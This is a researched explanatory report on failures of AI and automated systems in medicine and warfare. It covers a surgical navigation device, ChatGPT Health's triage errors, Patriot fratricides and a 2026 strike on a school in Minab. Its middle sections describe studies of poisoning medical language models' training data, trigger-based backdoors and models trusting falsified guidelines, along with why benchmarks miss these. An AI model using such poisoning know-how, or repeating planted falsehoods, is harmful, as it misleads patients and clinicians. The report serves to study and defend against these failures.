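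### Three ways to get from 8 reports to 100

The number of reports depends on three quantities:

reports = operations × malfunctions per operation × share of malfunctions reported.

Only the second of these three measures how dangerous the device is, and the FDA's files contain none of them. The invented numbers below show different ways the count could rise from 8 reports to 100.

| | Before | Wider use alone | Wider use and more reporting | Wider use and a worse device |
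|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 20,000 | 250,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Malfunctions per 1,000 operations | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Malfunctions | 40 | 500 | 200 | 500 |
| Share reported | 20% | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| Reports | 8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The device is as safe as before in two of the three outcomes, and malfunctions five times as often in the last. Someone who sees only the reports cannot tell which outcome occurred.

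Wider use is plausible for a product that was new in 2018, though use would have to have grown very sharply to explain the whole rise in reports. Hospitals may also have become more likely to report problems. In the 2023 recall, for example, Acclarent wrote to hospitals asking them to report any problems with the curette, and publicity about AI or a lawsuit may have a similar effect. If hospitals had instead become less likely to report, the true increase in malfunctions would be larger than the increase in reports.

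### What would settle it

To replace the invented numbers with real ones, investigators would need to know how many operations used TruDi each year, and how many of those had the AI features switched on. They could estimate the share of malfunctions that hospitals report if they searched a sample of surgical records for malfunctions and checked how many had been reported to the FDA.

They would also need the device's data from the operations that went wrong, including the software version, the instrument, the labels on the scan and the position shown on the screen. Medtronic's heart monitors show how useful such data can be. At least 16 reports to the FDA said that these monitors, which use AI, had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 episodes and concluded that the device had missed only one. It blamed some of the others on the way the data appeared on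 screen. If Medtronic is right, a simple count of the reports greatly overstates how often the device failed. But the company declined to explain fully what happened in each case, so outsiders can't check its conclusion.

Finally, investigators would need a comparison group, because surgeons sometimes injure patients whatever equipment they use. Ideally, they would randomly assign similar operations to TruDi with or without the AI features. Comparing the years before and after 2021 is much weaker, since the instruments, the surgeons and the mix of patients may all have changed. Comparing surgeons who use the features with those who do not is also much weaker, because surgeons may use route planning mainly in difficult cases.

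Even a good comparison would have to include many operations. Suppose one in 1,000 operations ordinarily caused a serious injury, which is another invented figure. Researchers would need about 23,500 operations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that risk with the usual statistical test. No single hospital could run such a study, so many hospitals would have to pool their records, voluntarily or because a regulator required it.

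Nobody outside the companies can tell from the public evidence whether the AI made sinus surgery more dangerous. But a ninefold rise in yearly reports, mostly about the same kind of error, was a good reason to investigate. Integra's statement that there is no credible evidence of a link is not very reassuring, because the companies hold much of the data that could reveal one.

### Clearance by comparison

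TruDi's AI would be easier to judge if someone had tested it on patients before the launch, but US rules rarely require that for devices. The FDA requires clinical trials for new drugs, while most AI devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, known as the predicate.

According to Innolitics' copy of the clearance summary, the application for TruDi's third version is dated 23 June 2023, and the FDA cleared the device 28 days later, on 21 July. The predicate was TruDi's second version. Engineers compared the system's readings with those of a highly accurate robot, tested the software's functions, and rehearsed a complete navigation procedure. The average error in the rehearsal was 1.2 millimetres, against 1.1 for the older version. The company submitted no clinical data, and the FDA did not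 need any. The new version let surgeons edit the anatomical labels by hand and see the planned route in three dimensions. The summary includes figures for how accurately the system locates the instrument, but not for how often the labels are right.

Two months later Acclarent issued the curette recall, which affected an update to the second version, which had served as the standard of comparison. The fault appeared only with a particular instrument, and the third version may not have had it. But a finding of equivalence does not establish whether the older device was safe enough.

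It is unclear whether the FDA ever reviewed the AI features separately. In Ralph's case, Acclarent's lawyer offered an affidavit on whether the agency had approved the addition of AI. The clearance number for the recalled 2023 software dates from 2019, two years before Acclarent announced the AI.

Alexander Everhart, an expert on device regulation at Washington University, told Reuters that the FDA's traditional approach is "not up to the task" of ensuring that AI devices are safe and effective. A real argument for the fast route is that requiring a clinical trial for every software update would also delay the updates that correct faults. That argument is much less persuasive for a new feature that could change what a surgeon does near an artery.

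Few AI devices have had the kind of test that TruDi lacked. Lunde (2026) searched trial registries and published research for all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, which enrols patients and then follows them, and only 12 of those had posted results. Three of the 1,357 had been studied for outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. That is very few, even though the search would miss unregistered studies and any that did not clearly name the device, and a tool that only sharpens an image hardly needs a trial that counts deaths.

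Recalls are another rough measure. Researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls, and 43% of those recalls came within a year of the device's authorisation. That was about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules, according to Reuters. TruDi's history shows that a recall of an AI device is not always due to a failure of AI. Hospitals may also keep a recalled product. In the curette case, they had to stop using the instrument with TruDi until they had installed new software. Still, so many early recalls suggest that makers are finding faults in use that they could have found in testing.

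### Watching devices after sale

A regulator that lets devices onto the market with little clinical testing depends heavily on detecting problems afterwards. The FDA does this mainly through the same reporting system that could not settle the TruDi case. Between 2021 and October 2025, the agency received at least 1,401 reports about products on its list of AI devices, and at least 115 of those reports mention software, algorithms or programming. The rest may concern broken hardware, or their writers may not have known that software was involved.

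Injury reports can be incomplete and late as well as vague. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study in *The BMJ* of summary reports, which let a manufacturer cover many incidents in one filing. The FDA said it ended a programme of this kind in 2019, but it continued the practice through exemptions that it never made public. In 57% of the summary reports, the maker had identified no problem with the device or its use. Another 11% wrongly stated that they covered a single event, which left nearly 12,000 events out of the count. Many reports were also late. The study looked at medical devices in general, so it does not show whether makers of AI devices report better or worse than others, but counts of reports about AI devices may have the same flaws.

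The FDA also has fewer specialists to read them. Current and former staff told Reuters that a unit of about 40 scientists who assessed AI devices, partly by trying to break them, lost about 15 people in the early 2025 cuts. The health department says the FDA is still recruiting and applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to any other product.

Outside the agency, the nonprofit ECRI, which publishes a yearly list of health technology hazards, opened its problem reporting network to AI errors in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). By November it had begun to receive reports. These may reveal faults that manufacturers describe badly or late, but they still won't show how many times a device worked properly.

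ECRI's other project could fill that gap. The FDA has contracted ECRI to help develop a way to measure how AI devices perform over time in the hospitals that use them, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, was still looking for hospitals to take part and gave no timetable.

Schabacker also advised hospitals to decide, before using an AI device, how they will detect a failure and who has the authority to take the device out of service. He doubted that a clinician's brief glance at an AI's reading of an X-ray offers much protection unless the hospital checks how often such glances catch serious errors. Health Data Management added that in an operating theatre, somebody must be able to override the device at once, and hospitals must settle who decides whether the whole unit should stop using it and who decides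 when it is safe to start again. A surgeon who distrusts the screen can ignore it during an operation, but later patients are still at risk if nobody at the hospital is responsible for switching the system off.

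## Language models that give medical advice, and falsehoods planted in their training data

More than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). Unlike a surgeon looking at a navigation screen, most people who ask a chatbot about their symptoms aren't trained to notice when something looks wrong, and no clinician sees the answer before they act on it. Chatbots run on large language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce likely replies.

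### Sending emergencies to hospital

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version that can read a user's medical records, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing its triage, meaning its advice on how urgently someone needs care. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, describe the design:

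1. They wrote 30 scenarios from 21 fields of medicine. Each had two versions, one with symptoms and history only and one that added findings such as blood tests.
2. Three physicians used clinical guidelines to decide the right advice for each.
3. The researchers varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles such as lack of insurance, and whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms. This made 16 variants of each version, or 960 prompts in all.
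4. Every prompt asked for an explanation, a confidence rating and one of four levels of urgency.

Half of the prompts had a single right answer. On those, the chatbot did worst at the two extremes.

| Right advice | Responses | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35% | 65% | – |
| Go to the emergency department | 64 | 48% | – | 52% |

It was right 93% of the time when the patient should see a doctor within weeks, and 77% when the patient should see one within a day or two.

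The 52% figure, which made headlines, is a poor estimate of the share of real emergencies the chatbot would miss, because all 64 emergency responses came from two scenarios. One was an asthma attack and the other was diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The chatbot gave insufficiently urgent advice in 28 of 32 asthma responses and 5 of 32 ketoacidosis responses. In a supplementary test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, it made no such error in 128 responses. Adding those responses to the total would reduce the 52% to 17%, so both figures mostly reflect which emergencies the researchers chose.

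The study is much better evidence that the chatbot recognised well-known emergencies but often failed when the danger lay in how the illness was likely to progress. In one asthma response, it described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing, then discounted it. Extra information did not always help. All 16 ketoacidosis responses were correct when the chatbot was given only symptoms, but 5 of 16 were wrong when it was also given laboratory results, and in some of those it called the results reassuring.

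ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a banner linking to a crisis line when a user may be at risk of suicide. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt had no test results and in none of the 16 when it included normal results. Normal blood tests do not make such a patient any safer. Only four of the 14 versions of seven scenarios triggered the banner, and it appeared less reliably for patients who had thought of a method than for one who had not. Few people would have predicted this effect of test results, but a tester could have found it easily by adding irrelevant details to a prompt and checking that the banner still appeared.

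### Was the test fair?

OpenAI told Medical Economics that the study did not reflect normal use, in which the chatbot can ask follow-up questions (*ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test*, 2026). It also said that only a limited number of people had access and that it was still improving the product. The company says ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (quoted in Healthcare Brew, 2026). This disclaimer is a weak defence, because OpenAI's launch announcement said the product would help judge how urgently to encourage users to see a clinician.

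The complaint about the format deserves more attention. In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) tested five other models on 17 scenarios of their own. Accuracy was 64% with exam-style instructions and 70% with messages like those a patient might type. They then ran one asthma case 25 times per model in each of two formats, one that required choosing one of four letters and one that allowed a free answer. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could answer freely. Two Gemini models did much the same, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

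A multiple-choice test can make a model look more dangerous than it is, but the paper's title overstates this effect. The researchers also gave GPT-5.2 the exact asthma prompts from the Mount Sinai study, in the version without test results, and it recommended emergency care in all 16. ChatGPT Health, which ran on a smaller model, had done so in only one of 16. The format was the same, so it cannot explain the difference. Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score on the other asthma case but got only 7 of these 16 right.

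Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in Australia. Language models wrote the scenarios for their study and graded the free-text answers, and two of the graders were among the models being tested. Neither study included a real conversation. Follow-up questions might well correct some of the bad answers, but Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that real patients also leave out symptoms and misapply good advice.

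Newer models seem to do better, though they still miss emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) compared three models on questions about breathing problems. Each gave 50 responses to high-risk questions, and the advice was not urgent enough in 4 of ChatGPT-5.5's, 8 of Gemini 3.5 Flash's and 11 of Grok 4.1's. Mount Sinai used different questions, so the drop from its 52% to ChatGPT-5.5's 8% does not measure progress. OpenAI's evaluation of its own free model, GPT-5.5 Instant, is encouraging but not independent. The company reports that physicians comparing answers found fewer missed warning signs in the model's answers than in those from older models or other physicians.

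Even a low error rate matters at this scale. If one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's weekly health users had a real emergency (an invented figure), then at an 8% miss rate it would tell about 1,800 people a week to wait. Some of them would have waited anyway, and ChatGPT may send other people to hospital who would otherwise have stayed at home. To know whether it does more good than harm, researchers would have to compare what happens to people with and without it.

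### Planting medical falsehoods

Nobody in those studies was trying to corrupt the models, but an attacker might do so by planting false or manipulated material in the training data, which is called data poisoning.

Alber and colleagues simulated such an attack in a January 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*. According to NYU Langone, the New York health system where the co-author Eric Oermann is a neurosurgeon, they added AI-written medical misinformation to the Pile, a popular collection of training text. Corrupting 0.001% of the data, or one token (a word or part of a word) in every 100,000, was enough to make models significantly more likely to produce harmful medical content. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports an increase of 4.8% in response to prompts designed to provoke bad answers. That effect is modest, and it does not mean that 4.8% of ordinary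 patients would get dangerous advice.

Such a small share can matter because a model's answer about a drug depends mainly on the training text about that drug and closely related ones. Billions of words about football and cookery do little to correct a medical falsehood. Suppose, with invented numbers, that honest writing on a rare treatment makes up 0.005% of a training set and an attacker adds another 0.001%. The planted material is then one-sixth of the training text about the treatment. If honest writing on a common subject makes up 0.5%, the same amount of planted text would be only about one part in 500 of the text on that subject. The real effect also depends on how the planted text is worded and how often the model is trained on it, but narrow topics are generally easier to distort.

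The standard medical benchmarks did not reveal the poisoned models. These benchmarks resemble medical exams, with questions spread over many subjects. If an exam has 1,000 questions and three concern the poisoned topic, getting all three wrong lowers the score by 0.3 percentage points. A score of about 80% would typically vary by more than that depending on which questions the exam happened to include. Benchmarks also give a harmless mistake the same weight as a potentially fatal one.

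### Screening the answers

Alber and colleagues also built a defence that checks a model's answers instead of trying to clean all its training data. The software compares the medical claims in an answer with a knowledge graph, a database of accepted relationships such as which drug treats which disease, and flags claims that do not match it. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content, and about four in five of its flags were correct.

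Those are good results for a filter that runs on ordinary consumer hardware. But as with the sepsis alarm, most of its warnings would be false if harmful content were rare. If half of the test passages were harmful, the reported figures would imply that the filter wrongly flags a little over 20% of sound passages. At that rate, if only one passage in 100 were harmful in real use, about 4% of its warnings would be right. A hospital could still use the filter to make a model rewrite flagged answers, but clinicians would soon tire of reading the warnings.

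A filter of this kind also depends on the graph being correct and current, and it may miss omissions, since an answer that leaves out a warning need not contain a false statement. Models also have trouble noticing omissions in what they read. *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* (2026) tested whether models could tell genuine clinical guidelines from falsified ones. The models picked the falsified guideline in 40.6% of 10,500 trials, and in 61.7% of the trials where the falsified version left out a drug warning. Models built to reason at length chose correctly 71% of the time, compared with 57% for the others.

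### Bigger training sets may not help

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that a successful attack took about the same number of planted documents in large training sets as in small ones. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The largest training set was about 43 times the size of the smallest, so the share of it that an attacker had to corrupt was roughly a fortieth as large.

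This result may not carry over to medical falsehoods. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Ordinary text does not contain an invented trigger, so adding more of it gives the model no examples that contradict the planted behaviour. True statements about a drug do contradict a false claim about it, and a larger training set will usually contain more of them. A constant number of planted documents might still be enough for an obscure drug that people rarely write about, but that would be much more surprising for a drug like aspirin.

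### From a false fact to a bad decision

Doctors rarely ask a model for an isolated fact. More often, they ask for something that relies on facts, such as a summary or a treatment plan. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, studied whether false facts carry over into later decisions, using capital cities instead of medicine. They trained eight models on false statements, such as "Berlin is the capital of France", and matching copies on true ones. When asked directly, the misinformed models preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of cases.

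The researchers then had the models play a game with a board of eight cities. A model answered yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital was in various groups of four, and a fixed rule turned the answers into a choice of city. Training on falsehoods made models choose the planted capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than truthful training did. A model could therefore repeat a falsehood almost every time but seldom act on it.

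The reverse also happened when the smallest model was trained on fewer false statements. It still favoured the true capital in some direct tests, yet the facts it got right there accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which its choice switched from the true capital to the planted one. Between two truthfully trained copies, only about three boards would have switched that way. Retraining on the truth restored the facts but not the decisions that depended on them. On a broad benchmark of 14,042 questions, a model trained on false capitals scored only 0.31 points below its truthfully trained counterpart, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

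If the same is true in medicine, testers could not adequately check a model's treatment plans by asking it whether a drug is safe in pregnancy. They would have to examine the plans. But the experiment did not closely resemble a realistic attack, because the models were mostly small and the falsehoods were heavily concentrated. In a second experiment, on false social media posts about arson in Australia's bushfires, the posts made up 1.76% of the additional training text, more than 1,000 times the share in the medical study.

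### Has poisoning hurt anyone?

None of these studies reports a patient harmed by poisoned training data, and Oermann himself presents the danger as hypothetical. The laboratory evidence shows that the attack can work and that common tests can miss it, but gives little indication of how often anyone tries it.

A lack of known cases is less reassuring for planted falsehoods than for faulty pumps, because models also make false statements without an attacker's help, and a doctor who spotted a planted falsehood would probably take it for an ordinary error. Tracing the falsehood to particular training documents would be difficult even for the developer, and nearly impossible for a hospital that rents the model.

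For now, ordinary errors deserve more of a hospital's attention than planted falsehoods do, because researchers can already measure such errors in products that people use. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (2026) argues that, for tools that look things up, malicious instructions in a web page or clinical note are often a more urgent risk than planted training data. The same weakness matters to armed forces, whose enemies have good reason to supply false documents or deceive sensors.

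### Developer or doctor?

In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, does not set policy. The paper drew more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

Groups representing doctors and hospitals want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). These groups have an obvious interest in that position, but they are largely right about the faults described here, because a doctor cannot inspect the training data and does not have time to test a device with a few thousand varied prompts.

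"The developer" may also be two companies, since many devices use a general model that another firm built. The FDA's paper recognises that this makes errors hard to attribute, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Under one idea in the paper, model builders could voluntarily give the agency confidential information about their models. The company selling the device would still have to show that it was safe and effective, as Applied Clinical Trials (2026) explained. That company may not know what data the model was trained on.

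The FDA is also considering testing these devices somewhat as medical schools test students, with benchmarks first and then evidence from real or realistic clinical work. The poisoning studies are a good reason to require the clinical evidence as well as the benchmarks. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports grading risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. It warns that badly judged rules could delay useful tools and discourage investment.

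Hospitals and doctors should keep some responsibility. They decide which patients a tool is for and which documents it can consult, and a doctor who signs an obviously dangerous prescription cannot blame the software alone. But someone using a chatbot at home has no doctor to share the responsibility, and the FDA's eventual rules might not cover the product. The Chamber wants the rules to exclude software that falls outside the legal definition of a medical device, which depends largely on what the maker intends the software to do. If the FDA agrees, OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT Health is not for diagnosis or treatment could help exempt it. Ramaswamy and colleagues would instead look at how people use such tools, and suggest that the tools may need safety evaluation before release, as medical devices do.

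## Patriot missiles that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003

In 2003, Patriot air-defence batteries that US forces had taken to Iraq shot down two friendly aircraft within 11 days, killing three airmen. The Patriot system used rules written by engineers, not machine learning. This report includes it because American and British investigators examined its failures and published much of what they found, which armed forces seldom do.

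A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control station with a small crew. The software tracks each object the radar detects and classifies it by its flight path and other features. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Patriot's main task in Iraq was to intercept ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, Patriot engaged all nine that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight successes and one probable success. Crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

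### The British Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes what happened:

1. The Patriot software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. Its criteria were very broad because they covered missiles of this kind from all over the world, and the descending jet met them.
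2. The battery sent a signal to the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which should have replied automatically. No reply came. The Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.
3. The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them and had about a minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace.
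4. They fired, and the missile killed both men in the Tornado instantly.

The crew had followed their rules and their training, which taught them to engage early and trust the system. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the software would have reclassified it as its flight path changed.

US Central Command blamed the failed IFF equipment and found no negligence by the crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed the equipment as one of eight contributory factors. Ground staff had tested it before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it responded to any signal during the mission. A check after take-off might have exposed the fault, and the commander who reviewed the board's findings recommended one for every aircraft.

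### The F-16 and the F/A-18

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot thought the radar belonged to an enemy battery and destroyed it with a missile. Nobody was hurt.

According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), commanders had meanwhile kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that somebody would take a second look before the system could fire. Hawley, an engineering psychologist, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and later studied the shootings for the Army.

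On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile near Karbala. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that in automatic mode the first available launcher would fire. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 returning from a mission and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

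Investigators disagree about what the radar had detected. Hawley says electromagnetic interference created a false missile track, and the interceptor's seeker then found the F/A-18 nearby. CNA (2018), a military research organisation, says the software misclassified the jet itself. An early-warning aircraft was already reporting the jet as friendly, but Patriot had not matched that report to its own track, and the operator did not examine the track before giving the order. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) offers an explanation that could partly reconcile the two accounts: when several Patriot radars close together tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false missile tracks. The Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

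According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and a command centre all reported a missile, and each grew more confident because the others agreed. Their agreement was weak evidence, because a common-cause failure, such as interference between the batteries' radars, could have produced all three reports.

### Almost everything in the sky was friendly

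Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the month in which Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles, or about 4,600 friendly flights per missile. The Defense Science Board rounds this to 4,000. The table assumes that the software correctly classifies all nine missiles but also misclassifies a small share of friendly flights as missiles.

| Friendly flights mistaken for missiles | Number of false alarms | Share of all alarms that are friendly aircraft |
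|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 31% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 98% |

If the software mistakes more than about one friendly flight in 4,600 for a missile, most of its alarms will be for friendly aircraft. The same arithmetic gave the sepsis alarm its low positive predictive value. Patriot did very well by a hospital's standards, since nine of its 11 engagements (82%) were against real missiles. Only 12% of the sepsis alerts at Michigan were correct. But a false engagement may kill a pilot within seconds, whereas a nurse can check a sepsis alert. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) reports that Army investigators called the rate of friendly shootings "unacceptable".

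The two shootings amount to one per 20,000 flights. The software must have misclassified aircraft more often, since some mistakes, like the one involving the F-16, did not lead to a Patriot launch. The roughly 60 batteries in the region also had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, so a tiny error rate per observation was enough to cause these mistakes.

### Who knew beforehand

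Hawley was not surprised, because his studies before the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984 had supported the view that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft. The mode's logic came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where far fewer objects could be mistaken for a target. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode.

That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control each step of an interception. Crews reported close calls with friendly aircraft, but none ended in a shooting, and the Army was very pleased with the system. It then reduced the training and experience of Patriot crews. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning against relying on automatic mode, but he failed to persuade the people developing the system and its training. After the 2003 shootings, an Army investigator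 told him that the paper had predicted everything.

Other evidence supports Hawley's account, which helps because people often remember their own warnings as clearer than they were. The Defense Science Board said that the IFF system had performed poorly in many exercises, and was "puzzled" that nobody had pushed through a fix. Operational tests had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, according to Ding, yet the Army neither corrected the fault nor taught crews about it. Pilots also knew of the danger, and UPI (2003) reported that White's last e-mail home named avoiding Patriots among his main concerns.

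So people had considered most of these dangers and dismissed them. The published evidence does not fully explain why, but the Army seems to have taken the close calls of 1991 as signs that the system worked. A redesign was also expensive by the time tests exposed a fault.

### Training, coupling or procurement?

Hawley puts much of the blame on training. He argues that crews learned drills by rote and practised too few difficult or ambiguous cases, so they had little basis for overruling the software. Ding doubts that better crews would have helped much, since they would still have had very little time and information. The Tornado case supports this objection in part, because the crew received no identification friend or foe (IFF) response from the aircraft and had one minute to decide. But the British found that a delay would probably have saved the aircraft, and a crew that had practised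 recognising false alarms might have waited.

Scharre instead attributes the shootings to complex, tightly coupled systems, in which some accidents are inevitable because one fault triggers the next too quickly for anyone to intervene. This explains the F/A-18 shooting fairly well, since few people would have predicted that a false track, an order to get ready and a seeker searching for a target would combine in that way. It is a poor explanation of the Tornado shooting because several of the faults behind it were known and fixable, as Scharre partly acknowledges.

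More usefully, Scharre observes that people limited the damage even though they had failed to prevent it. After a Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence, and they launched nothing more during the invasion. A fully autonomous system that nobody could switch off might have repeated the mistake until it ran out of missiles. The restriction was risky, since Air Force permission could easily have come too late to stop a ballistic missile, but luckily no more came.

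Ding attributes the problem to how the Pentagon buys software. Officials write detailed requirements, a contractor builds to them, and soldiers try the product only near the end, when major changes cost too much. Engineers call this the waterfall model. Hawley told Ding that one early Patriot interface was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway, having already spent the money.

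Ding finds similar problems in other accidents:

- In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The crew thought the aircraft was descending, as an attacker might, when it was climbing. An engineer with combat experience had argued during development for a display of how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, but the contractor left it out.
- In 1991 a timing error made a Patriot battery at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, miss an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers. Specialists had already written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.
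- In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit a tanker, and ten sailors died. Its touch-screen steering had confused the crew. When the Navy later surveyed its ships, sailors overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

This explains the overly broad missile criteria and the misleading word "ready" well, and experienced users might have caught both problems early. It does not explain the Tornado's faulty IFF or the battery's missing communications equipment. Ding's evidence that a different process prevents accidents is also weak. His example is flight-planning software that developers improved with constant user feedback during the 2021 Kabul airlift, but the airlift lasted 17 days and the software controlled no weapons.

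CNA also identifies failures outside the Patriot battery. Planners had not set up safe corridors for returning aircraft, and nobody made sure that Patriot crews and the early-warning aircraft had the same information about what was in the air. Fixing either problem could have protected White without changing the Patriot software. CNA notes that people also make such mistakes without automation. During the same invasion, American A-10 aircraft attacked a company of US Marines at Nasiriyah after the pilots heard that no friendly forces were there, and at least ten Marines died.

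The Army has since added oversight of firing decisions and taught crews that the system can be wrong. Yet in 2017 Hawley wrote that similar errors still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events did not follow the script. Crews of other air-defence systems have made similar errors, as in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18 after mistaking it for a missile. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement.

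### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it first issued in 2012. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets several conditions:

- Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.
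- Developers must test the hardware and software under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts.
- Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see what state the system is in, and switch its functions on and off by clear procedures.
- Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding.

The condition on controls addresses the kind of confusion that led to White's death. But Patriot would probably be exempt from the senior review, because the directive excludes human-supervised systems that defend bases against sudden or massed attacks. It would still have to meet the testing requirements. Hawley is generally sceptical of rules about human control. He wrote that air-defence systems had operated under such a rule for about 20 years, and that officials often treated it as satisfied if somebody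 was sitting at the console.

The directive relies on testing, but in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office, which independently assesses whether weapons work in realistic conditions, to cut its staff by about half. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. One aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as Senator Ruben Gallego's office (2026) quotes it.

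A regular review makes sense for a technology that changes this fast, and troops can also die if slow fielding leaves them without a working defence. The danger is that officials will count testing among the barriers. Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how the department would protect American and allied troops if the revision shortened testing or limited human judgement. Patriot's history justifies his question, but it also shows that testing alone is not enough. Tests and exercises before 2003 revealed some of the faults that later killed people, and the Army went to war without fixing them.

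## The 2026 missile strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the US military attacked a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, that its records listed as a naval facility. It had had years to identify the building, whereas the Patriot crews had about a minute to identify a moving aircraft. Planners had prepared the day's attacks with the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled targeting system. The error began in an old database entry, and officials disagree about how much the software contributed to the strike.

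### The strike and the dead

The strike on the school in Minab came on the first morning of a joint American and Israeli attack on Iran, which was a school day. According to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, staff at the Shajarah Tayyebeh school heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and called parents to fetch their children. Many children were still there when missiles hit the compound, which the school shared with a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The missiles struck at least five buildings and brought down the school.

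*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, reports that two US Navy Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis from March, reports three strikes on the compound, the second of which hit a prayer room where the principal had moved the children after the first. The Associated Press could not establish how many missiles hit the school. If time passed between strikes, investigators need to find out whether anyone could have used it to stop the next one.

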